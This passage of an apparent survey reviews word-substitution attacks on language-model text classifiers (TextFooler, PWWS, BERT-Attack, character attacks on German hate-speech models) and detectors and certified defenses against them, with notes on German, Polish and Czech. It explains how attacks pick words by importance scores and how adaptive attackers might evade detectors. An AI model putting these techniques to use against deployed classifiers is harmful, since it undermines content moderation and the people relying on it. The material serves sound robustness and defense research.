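Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar pattern in importance scores. Their RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged 118 of 4,000 news comments as toxic. In the false alarms they examined, SHAP sometimes concentrated the importance on one trigger, such as a swear word or a political term, that was not toxic in context. The scores suggest that these triggers caused the false alarms, but Dhara and Sheth looked only at selected cases and did not test this by removing or replacing the triggers.

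In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested single words by taking sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, and changing only the group that each sentence mentioned. This edit changes the meaning but not the correct label, and the inference requires only that the label stay the same. Four large language models judged 325 hateful templates, each with seven groups. The verdict depended on the group in 10.5% of the templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

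The largest effect was that Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For example, it did not label "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, but it did label the version about trans people as hateful. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

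False alarms had a different cause. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless texts about Black people, and 8 of those contained reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for only some groups. The 13 texts were 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. An analyst who compared only the overall error rates could easily have blamed the group's name instead of the slurs.

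### Tests that turn a shift into evidence

#### Restoring the original words

When an attack has changed several words, restoring them one at a time shows which edits are necessary for the flip. Suppose an attack changes "clever" to "smart" and "dull" to "tedious" in the toy sentence. The total falls to 1.5 − 2.0 − 0.1 = −0.6, and the label becomes negative. Restoring only "clever" raises the total to −0.1, so the label stays negative. Restoring only "dull" instead raises it to 0.2, so the label becomes positive again. The change to "tedious" is therefore necessary for the flip and the change to "smart" is not, even though "clever" was the most important word in the original.

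This restoration test can miss redundant edits, so the researcher should also make each edit on its own in the original text. FGWS is similar to the restoration test, but it replaces all rare words at once. SEP-Attack restores words one by one, but only to bring the text within its limit on changes. Neither study used restoration to check what an importance shift appeared to show.

#### Placing the word in unrelated texts

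A word that the model treats as a general cue should also affect predictions on texts unrelated to the attack. Xu and colleagues tested this on a large scale by measuring how many texts each word could flip to a different prediction, and XAI-Attack tests it with words chosen by their importance scores. Neither study compares these words with others of similar frequency and meaning in the same positions, which would help distinguish a learned cue from the effect of an unusual text.

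In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) tried a more natural version of the test. They took the most important words from existing texts and had GPT-2, an early language model, write new texts around them, asking for the opposite label. When they used LIME to select the words, 30% of the new hate-speech examples fooled the original classifier and 55% fooled another trained on different data. Because GPT-2 rewrote everything else, these rates do not isolate the effect of the chosen words. They also warn that naming one keyword as the sole cause of a decision may be too simple, since models also use combinations of words.

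#### Retraining with the cue balanced

The most demanding test is to change the training data. If a model learned from its training data that "strain" signals a bad film, then a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples containing "strain" should react to the word less. The researcher would need to train several models on each version of the data, because two training runs on the same data can also differ.

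Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how an importance score would change if a training example were missing, so they can suggest which examples to change. *Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applied them to a sentence that begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". A classifier had wrongly labeled it positive and given "best" the highest importance. The method traced this to training examples such as "another best of the year selection", where "best" is real praise.

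Meng and colleagues also edited training examples and retrained BERT. When they replaced a word with a synonym in one influential training example for each test text, accuracy on long film reviews fell from 93.2% to 68.1%. This suggests that the examples they identified matter. But the dataset has as many test reviews as training reviews (25,000 of each), so one edit per test review can alter a large part of the training data, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single cue.

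Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, comes closer to balancing one. A DistilBERT model learned from news comments in which mentions of certain groups often accompany toxicity. Surana then retrained it with weights that gave toxic and harmless comments about each group roughly equal influence. The original model ranked a toxic comment with no group mention above a harmless comment mentioning gay or lesbian people 80.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 91.7% of the time. For harmless comments mentioning white people, the figure rose from 78.0% to 88.4%.

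The model also ranked toxic comments about white people above harmless comments with no group mention less often (83.0% of the time, down from 94.8%). Both changes would be expected if the mention itself had been raising the toxicity score. Balancing did not remove the problem. Although the average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell, the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%.

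## Can importance scores reveal or undo an attack?

When an attack flips a label by replacing a few words, the new label often depends on those words, so removing one of them can bring the old label back. A detector can check for this reaction without the original text. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a negative film review containing the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier labeled the review positive. The table shows the predicted label's lead (its logit minus the other label's) when an unknown-word token replaces one word.

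| Word removed | Original review (labeled negative) | Edited review (labeled positive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

A lead below zero means the label changes. Removing either replacement changes the edited review's label back to negative, while the original keeps its negative label even without "worst". Unedited words also matter more after the attack. Removing "absolutely" lowers the lead by 3.23 in the edited review and by 0.03 in the original.

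The toy model shows how this reaction can mislead. "A ingenious film with a dull ending" has a total of −1.0. Removing "ingenious" lowers it to −1.3, so the label stays negative. The label flipped because the attack replaced "clever", and deleting the replacement does not restore "clever". Removing "dull", which the attack did not change, raises the total to 0.2 and makes the label positive again. A detector would flag the label as fragile but identify the wrong word as the cause. It could also raise a false alarm on the original sentence, where removing "clever" turns the label negative.

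### Measuring the reaction to a missing word

Mosca and colleagues call their score the word-level differential reaction (WDR). For word $i$ it is

$$\text{WDR}_i = f_{y^*}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{y \ne y^*} f_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of label $y$ and $y^*$ is the label predicted for the complete text. They compute the score for every word, sort the results, and pass the list to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The detector receives neither the words nor their positions. It needs one query to the classifier per word.

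The detector was trained on 3,000 long film reviews, half of them attacked with PWWS, with DistilBERT as the target. On new texts of the same kind, it had an F1 score of 92.1 out of 100. Half of the test texts were attacked, so this score is close to plain accuracy. Without retraining, the detector scored 94.2 against TextFooler, 88.0 against BAE and 93.1 on news stories attacked with PWWS. The frequency-based detector FGWS scored only 65.6 against BAE.

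On short film reviews, the F1 scores fell to between 68.5 and 74.1. The detector still caught 85.1% of the PWWS attacks on these reviews, but an F1 score of 74.1 implies that it also flagged about a third of the unedited ones. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may have only a few words that matter and so resemble an attacked text, as the toy sentence does.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* measures the reaction inside the model instead of at its output. The method ranks the words by gradient length and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each it computes

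$$s_i = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(x_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $e$ is the average of the vectors in the network's last layer. A small recurrent network then processes the importance and sensitivity of each word in the order of the text and decides whether someone has attacked it.

The experiments covered RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, on news, long film reviews and Yelp reviews. Accuracy was 85.9% to 91.9% against TextFooler and 75.5% to 87.0% against BERT-Attack. Five of the six BERT-Attack results therefore fell short of the paper's headline figure of over 85%.

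Attacked texts were about twice as sensitive as unedited ones whether the method masked important words (1.93 times) or random ones (1.88 times), so the instability seems to affect the whole text, as it did with "absolutely". Detection was still clearly worse with random words, at 60.6% to 84.6% against the two word-level attacks. But the random version also gives every selected word the same importance, so the recurrent network no longer receives the gradient scores, and the comparison cannot show which of the two changes made detection worse.

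### Patterns in the scores themselves

A detector can also learn directly from importance scores. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) cut or padded every text to 100 words and computed a SHAP value for each word and each label. With four news topics as labels, this gives 400 numbers per text, which they passed to a random forest, a support vector machine or a small neural network. They tested only LSTM classifiers and only the PWWS attack.

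The best F1 scores (out of 1) were 0.96 on long film reviews, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on news and 0.77 on the short reviews of SST-2. The Yelp result is based on only 940 texts, a fifth of which were used for testing. When Huber and colleagues plotted the importance scores for the news stories in two dimensions, the unedited stories formed four clusters, one per topic. Most attacked stories fell into a separate cluster regardless of their original topic.

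These patterns did not carry over well to other datasets. A detector trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on the long reviews, and one trained on the long reviews scored 0.56 on SST-2. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best transfer, from Yelp to the long reviews, scored 0.71. WDR may transfer better partly because it sorts its scores and so discards word positions, whereas this detector's input is tied to them.

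In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build a detector that uses four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients) and layerwise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer). A separate LSTM processes each method's scores, and another small network combines the four results. They tested the detector on one attack after training it on others. With BERT as the target, F1 scores ranged from 89.9 to 97.5 out of 100.

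A later test was less favorable. The GPS study reimplemented the detector because the original code was unavailable, and measured an accuracy of 75.6% to 91.7% against TextFooler. Shen and colleagues had reported F1 scores of 95.1 to 97.5 for the same attack. The two studies used different target models, so the gap may come from the models, the reimplementation or the method itself.

### Repairing the text

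TextShield also tries to undo the attack. If the detector raises an alarm, the corrector treats word $i$ as suspicious when its gradient score $R_i$ satisfies

$$R_i > R_{\min} + \beta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

The method replaces each suspicious word with its most frequent synonym and classifies the new text. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.4. In the attacked toy sentence, the unsigned weights are 1.2 for "dull", 0.3 for "ingenious" and 0.1 for "ending", so the threshold is 0.48 and only "dull" is suspicious. Replacing "dull" with a milder word could restore the positive label, but it would soften the criticism and leave the attacker's edit in place.

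The table shows BERT's accuracy without and with TextShield.

| Dataset | Unedited texts | After TextFooler | After PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 92.3% → 88.3% | 28.0% → 86.5% | 40.7% → 88.6% |
| News topics | 94.6% → 94.0% | 45.5% → 89.5% | 68.0% → 90.0% |
| Yahoo questions, by topic | 77.7% → 76.0% | 10.0% → 64.5% | 34.3% → 69.0% |

The corrector recovers most of the lost accuracy, but so does synonym encoding, which doesn't try to detect attacks. It maps words with similar meanings to the same input, so swapping one for another has little effect. Against TextFooler, synonym encoding reached 85.5%, 88.5% and 62.0% accuracy on the three datasets, within 2.5 points of TextShield, and it was slightly more accurate on unedited texts.

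Importance scores help to choose which words to correct. Accuracy on attacked texts fell by 7.3 to 10.6 points when Shen and colleagues replaced rare words instead of high-scoring ones, and by 5.8 to 7.0 points when they replaced all nouns and verbs. Against BERT-Attack, TextShield's accuracy was only 63.0% to 64.5%, although its detector had trained on examples from that attack. Another option besides correction is to train a classifier to abstain, which researchers have tried with edited German text.

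### Do the highest scores fall on the replaced words?

In the GPS experiments on Yelp reviews, the 20 words with the largest gradients included more than 80% of the replacements when the attack changed one to six words. Attention scores did much worse with heavier edits, identifying fewer than 40% of the replacements in the most heavily edited reviews. A list of 20 is generous, though, especially for short reviews, since it covers 13% of a 150-word review and two thirds of a 30-word one.

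Detection was usually better when the rankings were better. The rank correlation between the two was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. By dataset, it was 0.90 on news, 0.72 on Yelp, and only 0.26 on the long film reviews, where it was not statistically significant.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should not use importance to look for edited words. The attacker ranks words by their importance to the correct label, but the defender has only the wrong label to explain. In the toy sentence, the attacker finds that "clever" matters most for "positive", while the defender finds that "dull" matters most for "negative". Importance scores also pick out the words that carry the meaning of an unedited text, so masking those words changes the classifier's output and can cause a false alarm.

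RTD-Guard instead looks for words that seem out of place. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has replaced. The method masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, then queries the classifier twice, with and without the masks. If the predicted label's probability changes by more than about 0.3, the method flags the text as a likely attack. It needs no attacked texts for training.

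In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the predicted label from science and technology to world news. After masking, BERT gave the original label a probability of 96%, compared with 97% before the attack. One mask covered an unedited "chief" elsewhere in the story, so the method did not locate the edits perfectly.

With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, RTD-Guard caught 96.3% to 100% of attacks on BERT across three datasets and four attack methods. WDR caught 91.4% to 100%, and GradMask, which masks words with large gradients, caught 90.6% to 100%. Importance-based detection works fairly well in these tests but misses more attacks than RTD-Guard in the worst case. RTD-Guard was also faster, taking 35 seconds to process 2,444 news stories, compared with 384 seconds for WDR.

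Many of the edits are poor English, such as "hoax battalion leiter", which must make RTD-Guard's task easier. But one of the four attacks is a version of TextFooler with strict constraints that Morris and colleagues based on human ratings, and RTD-Guard caught at least 96.3% of those examples too. RTD-Guard's main practical limit is that it needs a suitable discriminator, the part of ELECTRA that spots replacements, for each language.

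#### Scores from a vote

Some defenses classify a text by majority vote. They make many copies with most words masked, label each copy with an ordinary classifier, and return the most common label. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, compute importance scores from the same votes at almost no extra cost. For a text with $d$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d} \Pr(\text{a copy receives the winning label} \mid \text{the copy contains word } i)$$

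The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote, and they rank words in the same order as the Shapley values of the voting classifier.

Wang and Jia deleted the 10% of words with the highest scores and measured how often the label changed. The base model was BERT and the attack was TextFooler.

| Scores | Texts | SST-2 | Long film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | Unedited | 36.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
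| EnsembleSHAP | Attacked | 68.0% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Shapley values | Unedited | 32.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Shapley values | Attacked | 60.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| LIME | Unedited | 12.5% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| LIME | Attacked | 10.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |

With EnsembleSHAP and Shapley values, deleting a few high-scoring words changes the label much more often in attacked texts than in unattacked ones. The comparison between methods is less fair because Wang and Jia, to save time, computed the Shapley and LIME scores for BERT alone, while the test measured the voting classifier's label. A changed label also doesn't prove that the deleted words came from the attacker, since deleting an original word such as "dull" would count as a success too if the label changed.

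Some flips leave the explanation nearly unchanged, so a text may have been edited even if its importance scores look normal. Wang and Jia prove that this problem is limited for the voting classifier. An edit can change the vote only in copies that contain an edited word. If each copy keeps $k$ words and the old label led the new one by $\Delta$ before the attack, the edited words' scores for the new label must rise by at least $\Delta/(2k)$ in total. With a lead of 0.8 and 10 words per copy, that is 0.04. If the attacker edits three words, the average rise must be at least 0.013, which is large in a 50-word text, where no score can exceed 0.02. With eight edited words, the minimum average is only 0.005. Wang and Jia use this bound to derive a minimum number of edited words that must appear among the top scores, and the guarantee weakens as the attacker edits more words.

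### How many alarms are real?

Detector tests usually use equal numbers of attacked and unedited texts. In practice, attacks may be rare, and most alarms can then be false even if the detector is good. If a share $\pi$ of all texts is attacked, the detector catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

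On long film reviews attacked with PWWS, one version of the WDR detector caught 95.2% of the attacks and flagged 10.5% of the unedited reviews. If 100 out of 10,000 reviews are attacked, it catches about 95 of them and raises about 1,040 false alarms, so only 8.4% of the reviews it flags have been attacked.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms if half are attacked | Real alarms if 1% are attacked |
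|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR, standard threshold | 95.2% | 10.5% | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| WDR, more cautious threshold | 98.4% | 17.7% | 84.8% | 5.3% |
| RTD-Guard, against TextFooler | 98.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 9.0% |

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If a detector caught every attack but had a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 9.2% of its alarms would be real. For half of WDR's alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

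Correction can also lower overall accuracy when attacks are rare. If 1% of long film reviews were attacked with TextFooler, BERT's overall accuracy would be 91.7% without TextShield and 88.3% with it, because the loss on unedited reviews outweighs the gain on attacked ones. TextShield would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 6.4% of the reviews were attacked. On news, where it does less harm to unedited texts, the threshold is about 1.3%. A service might still accept the lower accuracy if a successful attack does it much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

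### New attacks and attackers who adapt

A detector that learns from known attacks may fail on new ones. GPS had an F1 score of 0.84 on BERT-Attack after training on TextFooler, but only 0.65 after training on misspellings. RTD-Guard avoids this dependence by not training on attacks, though it still relies on replacements looking out of place.

An attacker who knows about the detector is a harder problem. In tests of both this detector and the defense by Hauser and colleagues, the attacks searched only for edits that fool the classifier, so the reported detection rates apply to attackers who ignore the detector. A real attacker might query the detector too. Mosca and colleagues expect that defenses like theirs could lead to attacks whose effect does not depend on a few words, and they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

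### What certified robustness guarantees

A certified defense offers a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the label. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, define this for word substitution. Each word $w$ has a set of permitted synonyms, usually its nearest neighbors among word vectors, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains every text that results from replacing any number of words in $x$ with their synonyms. The classifier is certifiably robust on $x$, with correct label $y$, if

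$$f(x') = f(x) = y \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)$$

An adaptive attacker cannot get around such a proof by searching longer. But the guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, and Bouri and colleagues point out that defenders often cannot know which list an attacker will use. The list must also be accurate, because if it contains an antonym that reverses a review's verdict, a certified classifier is guaranteed to mislabel the reversed review.

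There are too many combinations to test one by one, so most methods compute bounds. Interval bound propagation encloses the vectors of a word and its synonyms in a box and calculates how far the outputs could move at each layer. In the toy model, if "smart" is the only permitted replacement for "clever" and no other word can change, the total lies between 0.2 and 0.7, so the positive label is certified. Also allowing "ingenious" lowers the minimum to −1.0, and the certificate fails. The range is exact for this model, but in a deep network the boxes tend to grow with every layer, so a classifier can fail the test even when no harmful substitution exists. Shen and colleagues left the method out of their BERT experiments because earlier work had found BERT too hard to verify tightly.

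S-GBT works with limits on the model's derivatives. If $\delta$ is the change in the input vectors, output $i$ changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

where $M$ limits the first derivatives and $T$ the second. Training penalizes both, which makes the output flatter and smoother. However, $M$ already limits the slope everywhere in the input space, so if that space includes the straight line between the two inputs, the first sum is a valid limit by itself. The second sum can only loosen this bound, and any benefit must come from the effect of the penalty on training.

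Bouri and colleagues report certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, about 23 points higher than an earlier method that limits only the first derivatives. Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and BERT labeled only 77.7% of the unedited Yahoo questions correctly in the TextShield experiments, so the 90.7% probably comes from an easier version of the task or a different denominator. Their method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks, not transformers.

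Voting can provide certificates for transformers because it treats the base model as a black box. If each copy masks 80% of the words, one edited word appears in 20% of the copies, two in about 36% and three in about 49%. Each affected copy can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe from one edit if the winner leads by more than 40 percentage points, from two if it leads by more than 72, and from three only if the vote is almost unanimous. The certificate covers any replacement word, not just listed synonyms, but it holds only with high probability because the defender samples the copies at random. Masking 90% of the words could extend it to six edits, but the base model would then receive only two words of a 20-word review.

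## What happens with German text?

Nearly all of the attacks and synonym lists in the previous sections come from research on English, where an attacker can usually replace one word and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In German, replacing one word often requires changing others. "Ein langweiliger Film" means "a boring film". "Film" is masculine and "Produktion" is feminine, so replacing "Film" with "Produktion" also requires changing the article and the adjective, which gives "eine langweilige Produktion". An attack that replaces only the noun produces "ein langweiliger Produktion", which German readers would immediately recognize as a mistake.

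### Agreement between words

*GRUFF* (2026), a test of how language models use pronouns, notes that German marks gender on articles, nouns and pronouns. Adjective endings also depend on gender, case and number. Replacing a noun can even change the verb form. In *The Lou Dataset*, Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024) reword "Die Konsumenten müssen gut begleitet werden" ("Consumers must be well supported") using "konsumierende Zielgruppe" ("consuming target group"). The new subject is singular, so "müssen" becomes "muss". Such changes are easy to miss. One sentence in the dataset begins "Jede anbietende Person soll an seinem Standort", but the feminine noun "Person" requires "ihrem".

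Agreement makes it harder to stay within a limit on changed words. If an attack may change 10% of a 20-word review, it can change two words, but "eine langweilige Produktion" requires changing three. The attack could use a noun of the same gender, such as "Streifen", an informal word for a film, but that leaves fewer candidates. When a search that tests one word at a time tries "ein langweiliger Produktion", the change in the classifier's output also mixes the effect of the new noun with the effect of the broken grammar, and either could cause a label flip.

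Importance shifts also become harder to interpret. Suppose an additive sentiment model has learned a weight of −1.5 for "langweiliger" and −1.1 for "langweilige", because the two forms appeared in different training reviews, and gives articles and nouns a weight of 0. Changing "ein langweiliger Film" to "eine langweilige Produktion" then shifts the adjective's score by +0.4. This accounts for the entire importance shift, even though the adjective still means "boring" and changed only to agree with the noun. Comparing this edit with "ein langweiliger Streifen", where the adjective keeps its form, would show that the shift comes from the adjective's ending.

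Language models seem to use grammatical agreement. *GRUFF* found that they chose pronouns more accurately and robustly in German than in English, and attributed this to German's more explicit marking of gender. A classifier built on such a model might therefore react to a wrong ending, although *GRUFF* did not test classifiers.

German verbs can also consist of two separate words. In "Der Film regt mich auf" ("The film annoys me"), "regt" and "auf" form one verb, so replacing the verb with "ärgert" removes two words and adds one. The deletion score for "regt" or "auf" measures the effect of removing only half the verb.

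### Compounds and subwords

German writes compounds as single words. "Audience reactions" is "Zuschauerreaktionen", so an English text has two words to delete or replace where the German text has one. A word-level method gives the compound a single importance score, which cannot show which part mattered. To replace just the first part, an attack has to build a new compound, such as "Publikumsreaktionen", which needs an extra "s" between the parts. No synonym list can contain every compound, since German speakers constantly form new ones.

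Tokenisers tend to split long compounds into several subwords, so the difficulty BAE and BERT-Attack have with split words is likely to arise more often in German. With 50 proposals for each subword, a compound of four subwords would give BERT-Attack 6.25 million combinations.

The models that propose and check replacements may also capture the meaning of compounds less well in German than in English. In *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025) tested whether German BERT's internal representations reveal how closely a compound's meaning follows from its parts. Their best results for 868 compounds were clearly worse than those reported for English. They suggest this is because German forms compounds more freely, which makes the parts more ambiguous. If so, a similarity check based on such a model could fail to detect that replacing one part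 has changed the meaning of the whole word.

The number of subwords also depends on the model. Waldis and colleagues counted how many tokens a text gains when it names both women and men, as in "Konsumentinnen und Konsumenten". The average was 5.3 for GBERT, a German version of BERT, and 9.9 for the English model RoBERTa. The same edit therefore lengthens the list of importance scores more for RoBERTa than for GBERT. But Waldis and colleagues found no clear correlation between the number of added tokens and the effect on predictions, so extra tokens alone do not seem to cause label flips.

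### Finding German synonyms

TextFooler's word vectors and the WordNet database cover English. German has a similar database, GermaNet, but it lists words in their base form. An attack that looks up "langweilig" and finds "öde" still has to turn it into "öder" before it can replace "langweiliger" in "ein langweiliger Film". It also has to distinguish capital from lowercase letters, because "fragen" means "to ask" and "Fragen" means "questions".

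Masked language models avoid the first problem because they propose words in a form that suits the sentence. In *Robustness Evaluation of the German Extractive Question Answering Task*, Satheesh, Beckh and colleagues (2025) chose this approach after finding that most features of CheckList, a supposedly multilingual testing tool, support only English. They hid a verb in each question, let a multilingual model fill the gap, and measured how well eight question-answering models still found the answer in a passage. The score for overlap with the correct answer fell by 5.5% to 7.6%.

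They did not check the synonyms by hand, and their results suggest that many were poor. Deleting a verb from the question lowered the score by only 4.6% to 6.8%, and replacing it with the supposed synonym lowered the score more in all eight models. A real synonym should lower it less than deletion does. The masked model probably often proposed a verb that fit the sentence but changed the meaning of the question, just as BAE may replace "good" with "bad". The task is also not classification, so these figures don't measure label flips.

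### What Polish and Czech suggest

Polish and Czech change the endings of nouns and adjectives even more than German does. *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on Polish, Czech and English classifiers, using a BERT-type model trained for each language. All the attacks ranked words by masking them, and every edited text had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, as measured by a multilingual encoder. WordNetTextFooler takes its synonyms from WordNet and allows for inflected forms. The last three columns show how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy.

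| Dataset | Labels | Mean length (words) | Accuracy before | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news topics | 4 | 38 | 94.7% | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Polish Wikipedia topics | 34 | 186 | 94.9% | 8.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Czech news topics | 37 | 247 | 83.3% | 10.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| English film reviews | 2 | 211 | 95.2% | 19.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Polish reviews | 2 | 129 | 98.3% | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
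| Czech film reviews | 3 | 50 | 86.6% | 22.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The table only partly supports Walkowiak and colleagues' conclusion that the English model is more robust than the others on topics and less robust on sentiment. TextFooler lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for the English and Polish topic classifiers, and it lowered accuracy more on Czech film reviews than on English ones. It also lowered accuracy more than TextBugger on all six datasets, although Walkowiak and colleagues name TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word replacements, as the most effective attack.

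The datasets differ in length, number of labels and initial accuracy, so the gaps in results cannot be attributed to language. Nobody checked whether the edited Polish and Czech sentences were grammatical. WordNetTextFooler's small effect in Czech could mean that the classifiers are robust, or just that the attack found few usable synonyms.

In a second experiment, Walkowiak and colleagues trained one multilingual model on Polish and English versions of the same reviews. They then replaced nouns with synonyms and kept the cases in which the prediction changed. Some of the Polish synonyms were ordinary inflected nouns, while others had the same form in several grammatical cases. Using a method based on Integrated Gradients, they looked for the connections inside the network that mattered most for each kind of edit. They then tested how well these parts of the network, called circuits, classified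 attacked reviews on their own.

The circuits for inflected nouns did best on average. Against WordNetTextFooler, for example, they were right 58.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the circuits for unchanging nouns and 55.0% for the English ones. Walkowiak and colleagues take this as a sign that processing inflection makes a model more robust. But with only two labels, guessing would be right about half the time, and most of the circuits did little better than that even without an attack.

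Only the smallest circuits, with 50 connections, clearly worked. The circuit for inflected nouns was right 89.1% of the time before an attack and 67.5% under TextFooler, while the one for unchanging nouns fell from 70.2% to 55.0%. The inflected-noun circuit was more accurate from the start and lost more accuracy under attack, although the two measurements used different texts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that inflection protects a classifier.

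Importance scores can still guide an attack in an inflected language. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) reports that choosing which Polish words to attack by their importance scores worked significantly better than choosing them at random. The attribution method mattered on some datasets but not on others. Against a Polish BERT, the attack success rate on one dataset was 12% with the plain gradient and 22% with SHAP, while on another it was 3% with all six methods.

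### Attacks on German hate-speech classifiers

The most direct evidence on German comes from Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*. They fine-tuned GBERT on two binary-labelled datasets of German posts, HASOC 2019 and GermEval 2021, and attacked it using access to its internals. Each attack ranks the words by attention and starts with the highest-ranked word.

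The baseline word attack uses a masked language model to replace important words and to insert new words beside them, as BAE does. A stricter version also requires the edited text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9363 to the original, and the new word to be the same part of speech as the word it targets. A third attack swaps, inserts or deletes characters within important words.

| | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
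|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 84% | 69% |
| Success of baseline word attack | 8.49% | 60.3% |
| Success of word attack with constraints | 4.03% | 49.8% |
| Success of character attack | 73.1% | 93.5% |

The constrained word attack would lower accuracy from 84% to about 81% on HASOC and from 69% to about 35% on GermEval, assuming the success rates refer to texts that the model labeled correctly before the attack, as is usual. The constraints removed more than half of the successful attacks on HASOC but only a sixth on GermEval.

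The large gap between the datasets is probably partly due to the weaker GermEval model. Of the 2,276 GermEval comments that Waldis and colleagues counted, 65% are not toxic, so a classifier that always predicted "not toxic" would be right on 65% of them. The model's 69% accuracy is only slightly better, and small edits may easily change its predictions for many comments. Khan and colleagues do not report the model's initial confidence, which would help test this explanation.

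The part-of-speech constraint is also weaker in German than it looks. "Film" and "Produktion" are both nouns, so the constraint lets one replace the other even if the article and adjective no longer agree with the noun. Khan and colleagues did not ask readers whether the edited posts were grammatical or still deserved their original label. Without a human check like the one Hauser and colleagues did for English, the 4.03% and 49.8% are only rates of label flips, and it is unknown how many of those flips are real classifier errors.

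Misspellings were far more effective than word replacements on both datasets, but they are easier to defend against. One defense replaces unknown words with similarly spelled words from the training data, which lowered the success rate of the character attack to 9.5% on HASOC and 5.3% on GermEval. Another retrains the classifier with an extra label, "abstain", for edited texts, which lowered the rate to 1% on HASOC and 11.1% on GermEval. However, a post labeled "abstain" gets no useful classification. Khan and colleagues give no results for either defense against the word attacks.

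Training on GAHD, a German collection of adversarial hate-speech examples that annotators helped build, made classifiers clearly more robust, according to *Erstellung eines Benchmark-Datensatzes für eine robuste deutsche Hassredeerkennung*.

### Rewordings that nobody designed as attacks

Labels also flip when people reword German texts for reasons unrelated to fooling a classifier. German traditionally uses masculine plurals such as "Konsumenten" for mixed groups. Gender-fair language replaces them, and the Lou dataset contains six ways of doing this:

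| Strategy | Example for "Konsumenten" |
|---|---|
| Naming women and men | Konsumentinnen und Konsumenten |
| Gender star | Konsument*innen |
| Gender colon | Konsument:innen |
| Gender gap | Konsument_innen |
| Neutral wording | konsumierende Zielgruppe |
| De-e, a proposed fourth gender | Konsumenterne |

Waldis and colleagues took 200 test texts from each of three German collections and produced 3,600 rewordings. Eight native speakers wrote the first 1,200, and a professional proofreader corrected 16.9% of them. Typical errors included pronouns and compounds that the writers had not adapted to the new noun. A second professional checked a fifth of the texts and agreed with the first in 95% of cases. The researchers also checked some rewordings by hand and found that the correct labels still applied.

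The texts covered seven tasks, including stance, sentiment, hate speech and toxicity. Of the 16 models, ten were fine-tuned classifiers and six were prompted large language models. On average, a rewording changed 4.6% of the predicted labels. The highest rate was 10.9%, for GermEval toxicity with the gender colon. Among the fine-tuned classifiers, German models changed their labels least often and English ones most often.

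These rates should be much lower than those of an attack, because nobody searched for the most damaging rewording. On the German GermEval toxicity data, the constrained attack by Khan and colleagues flipped 49.8% of the labels, over four times the highest rate in Lou. The comparison is rough because Lou's figure averages over many models and covers only texts that mention people in a gendered form.

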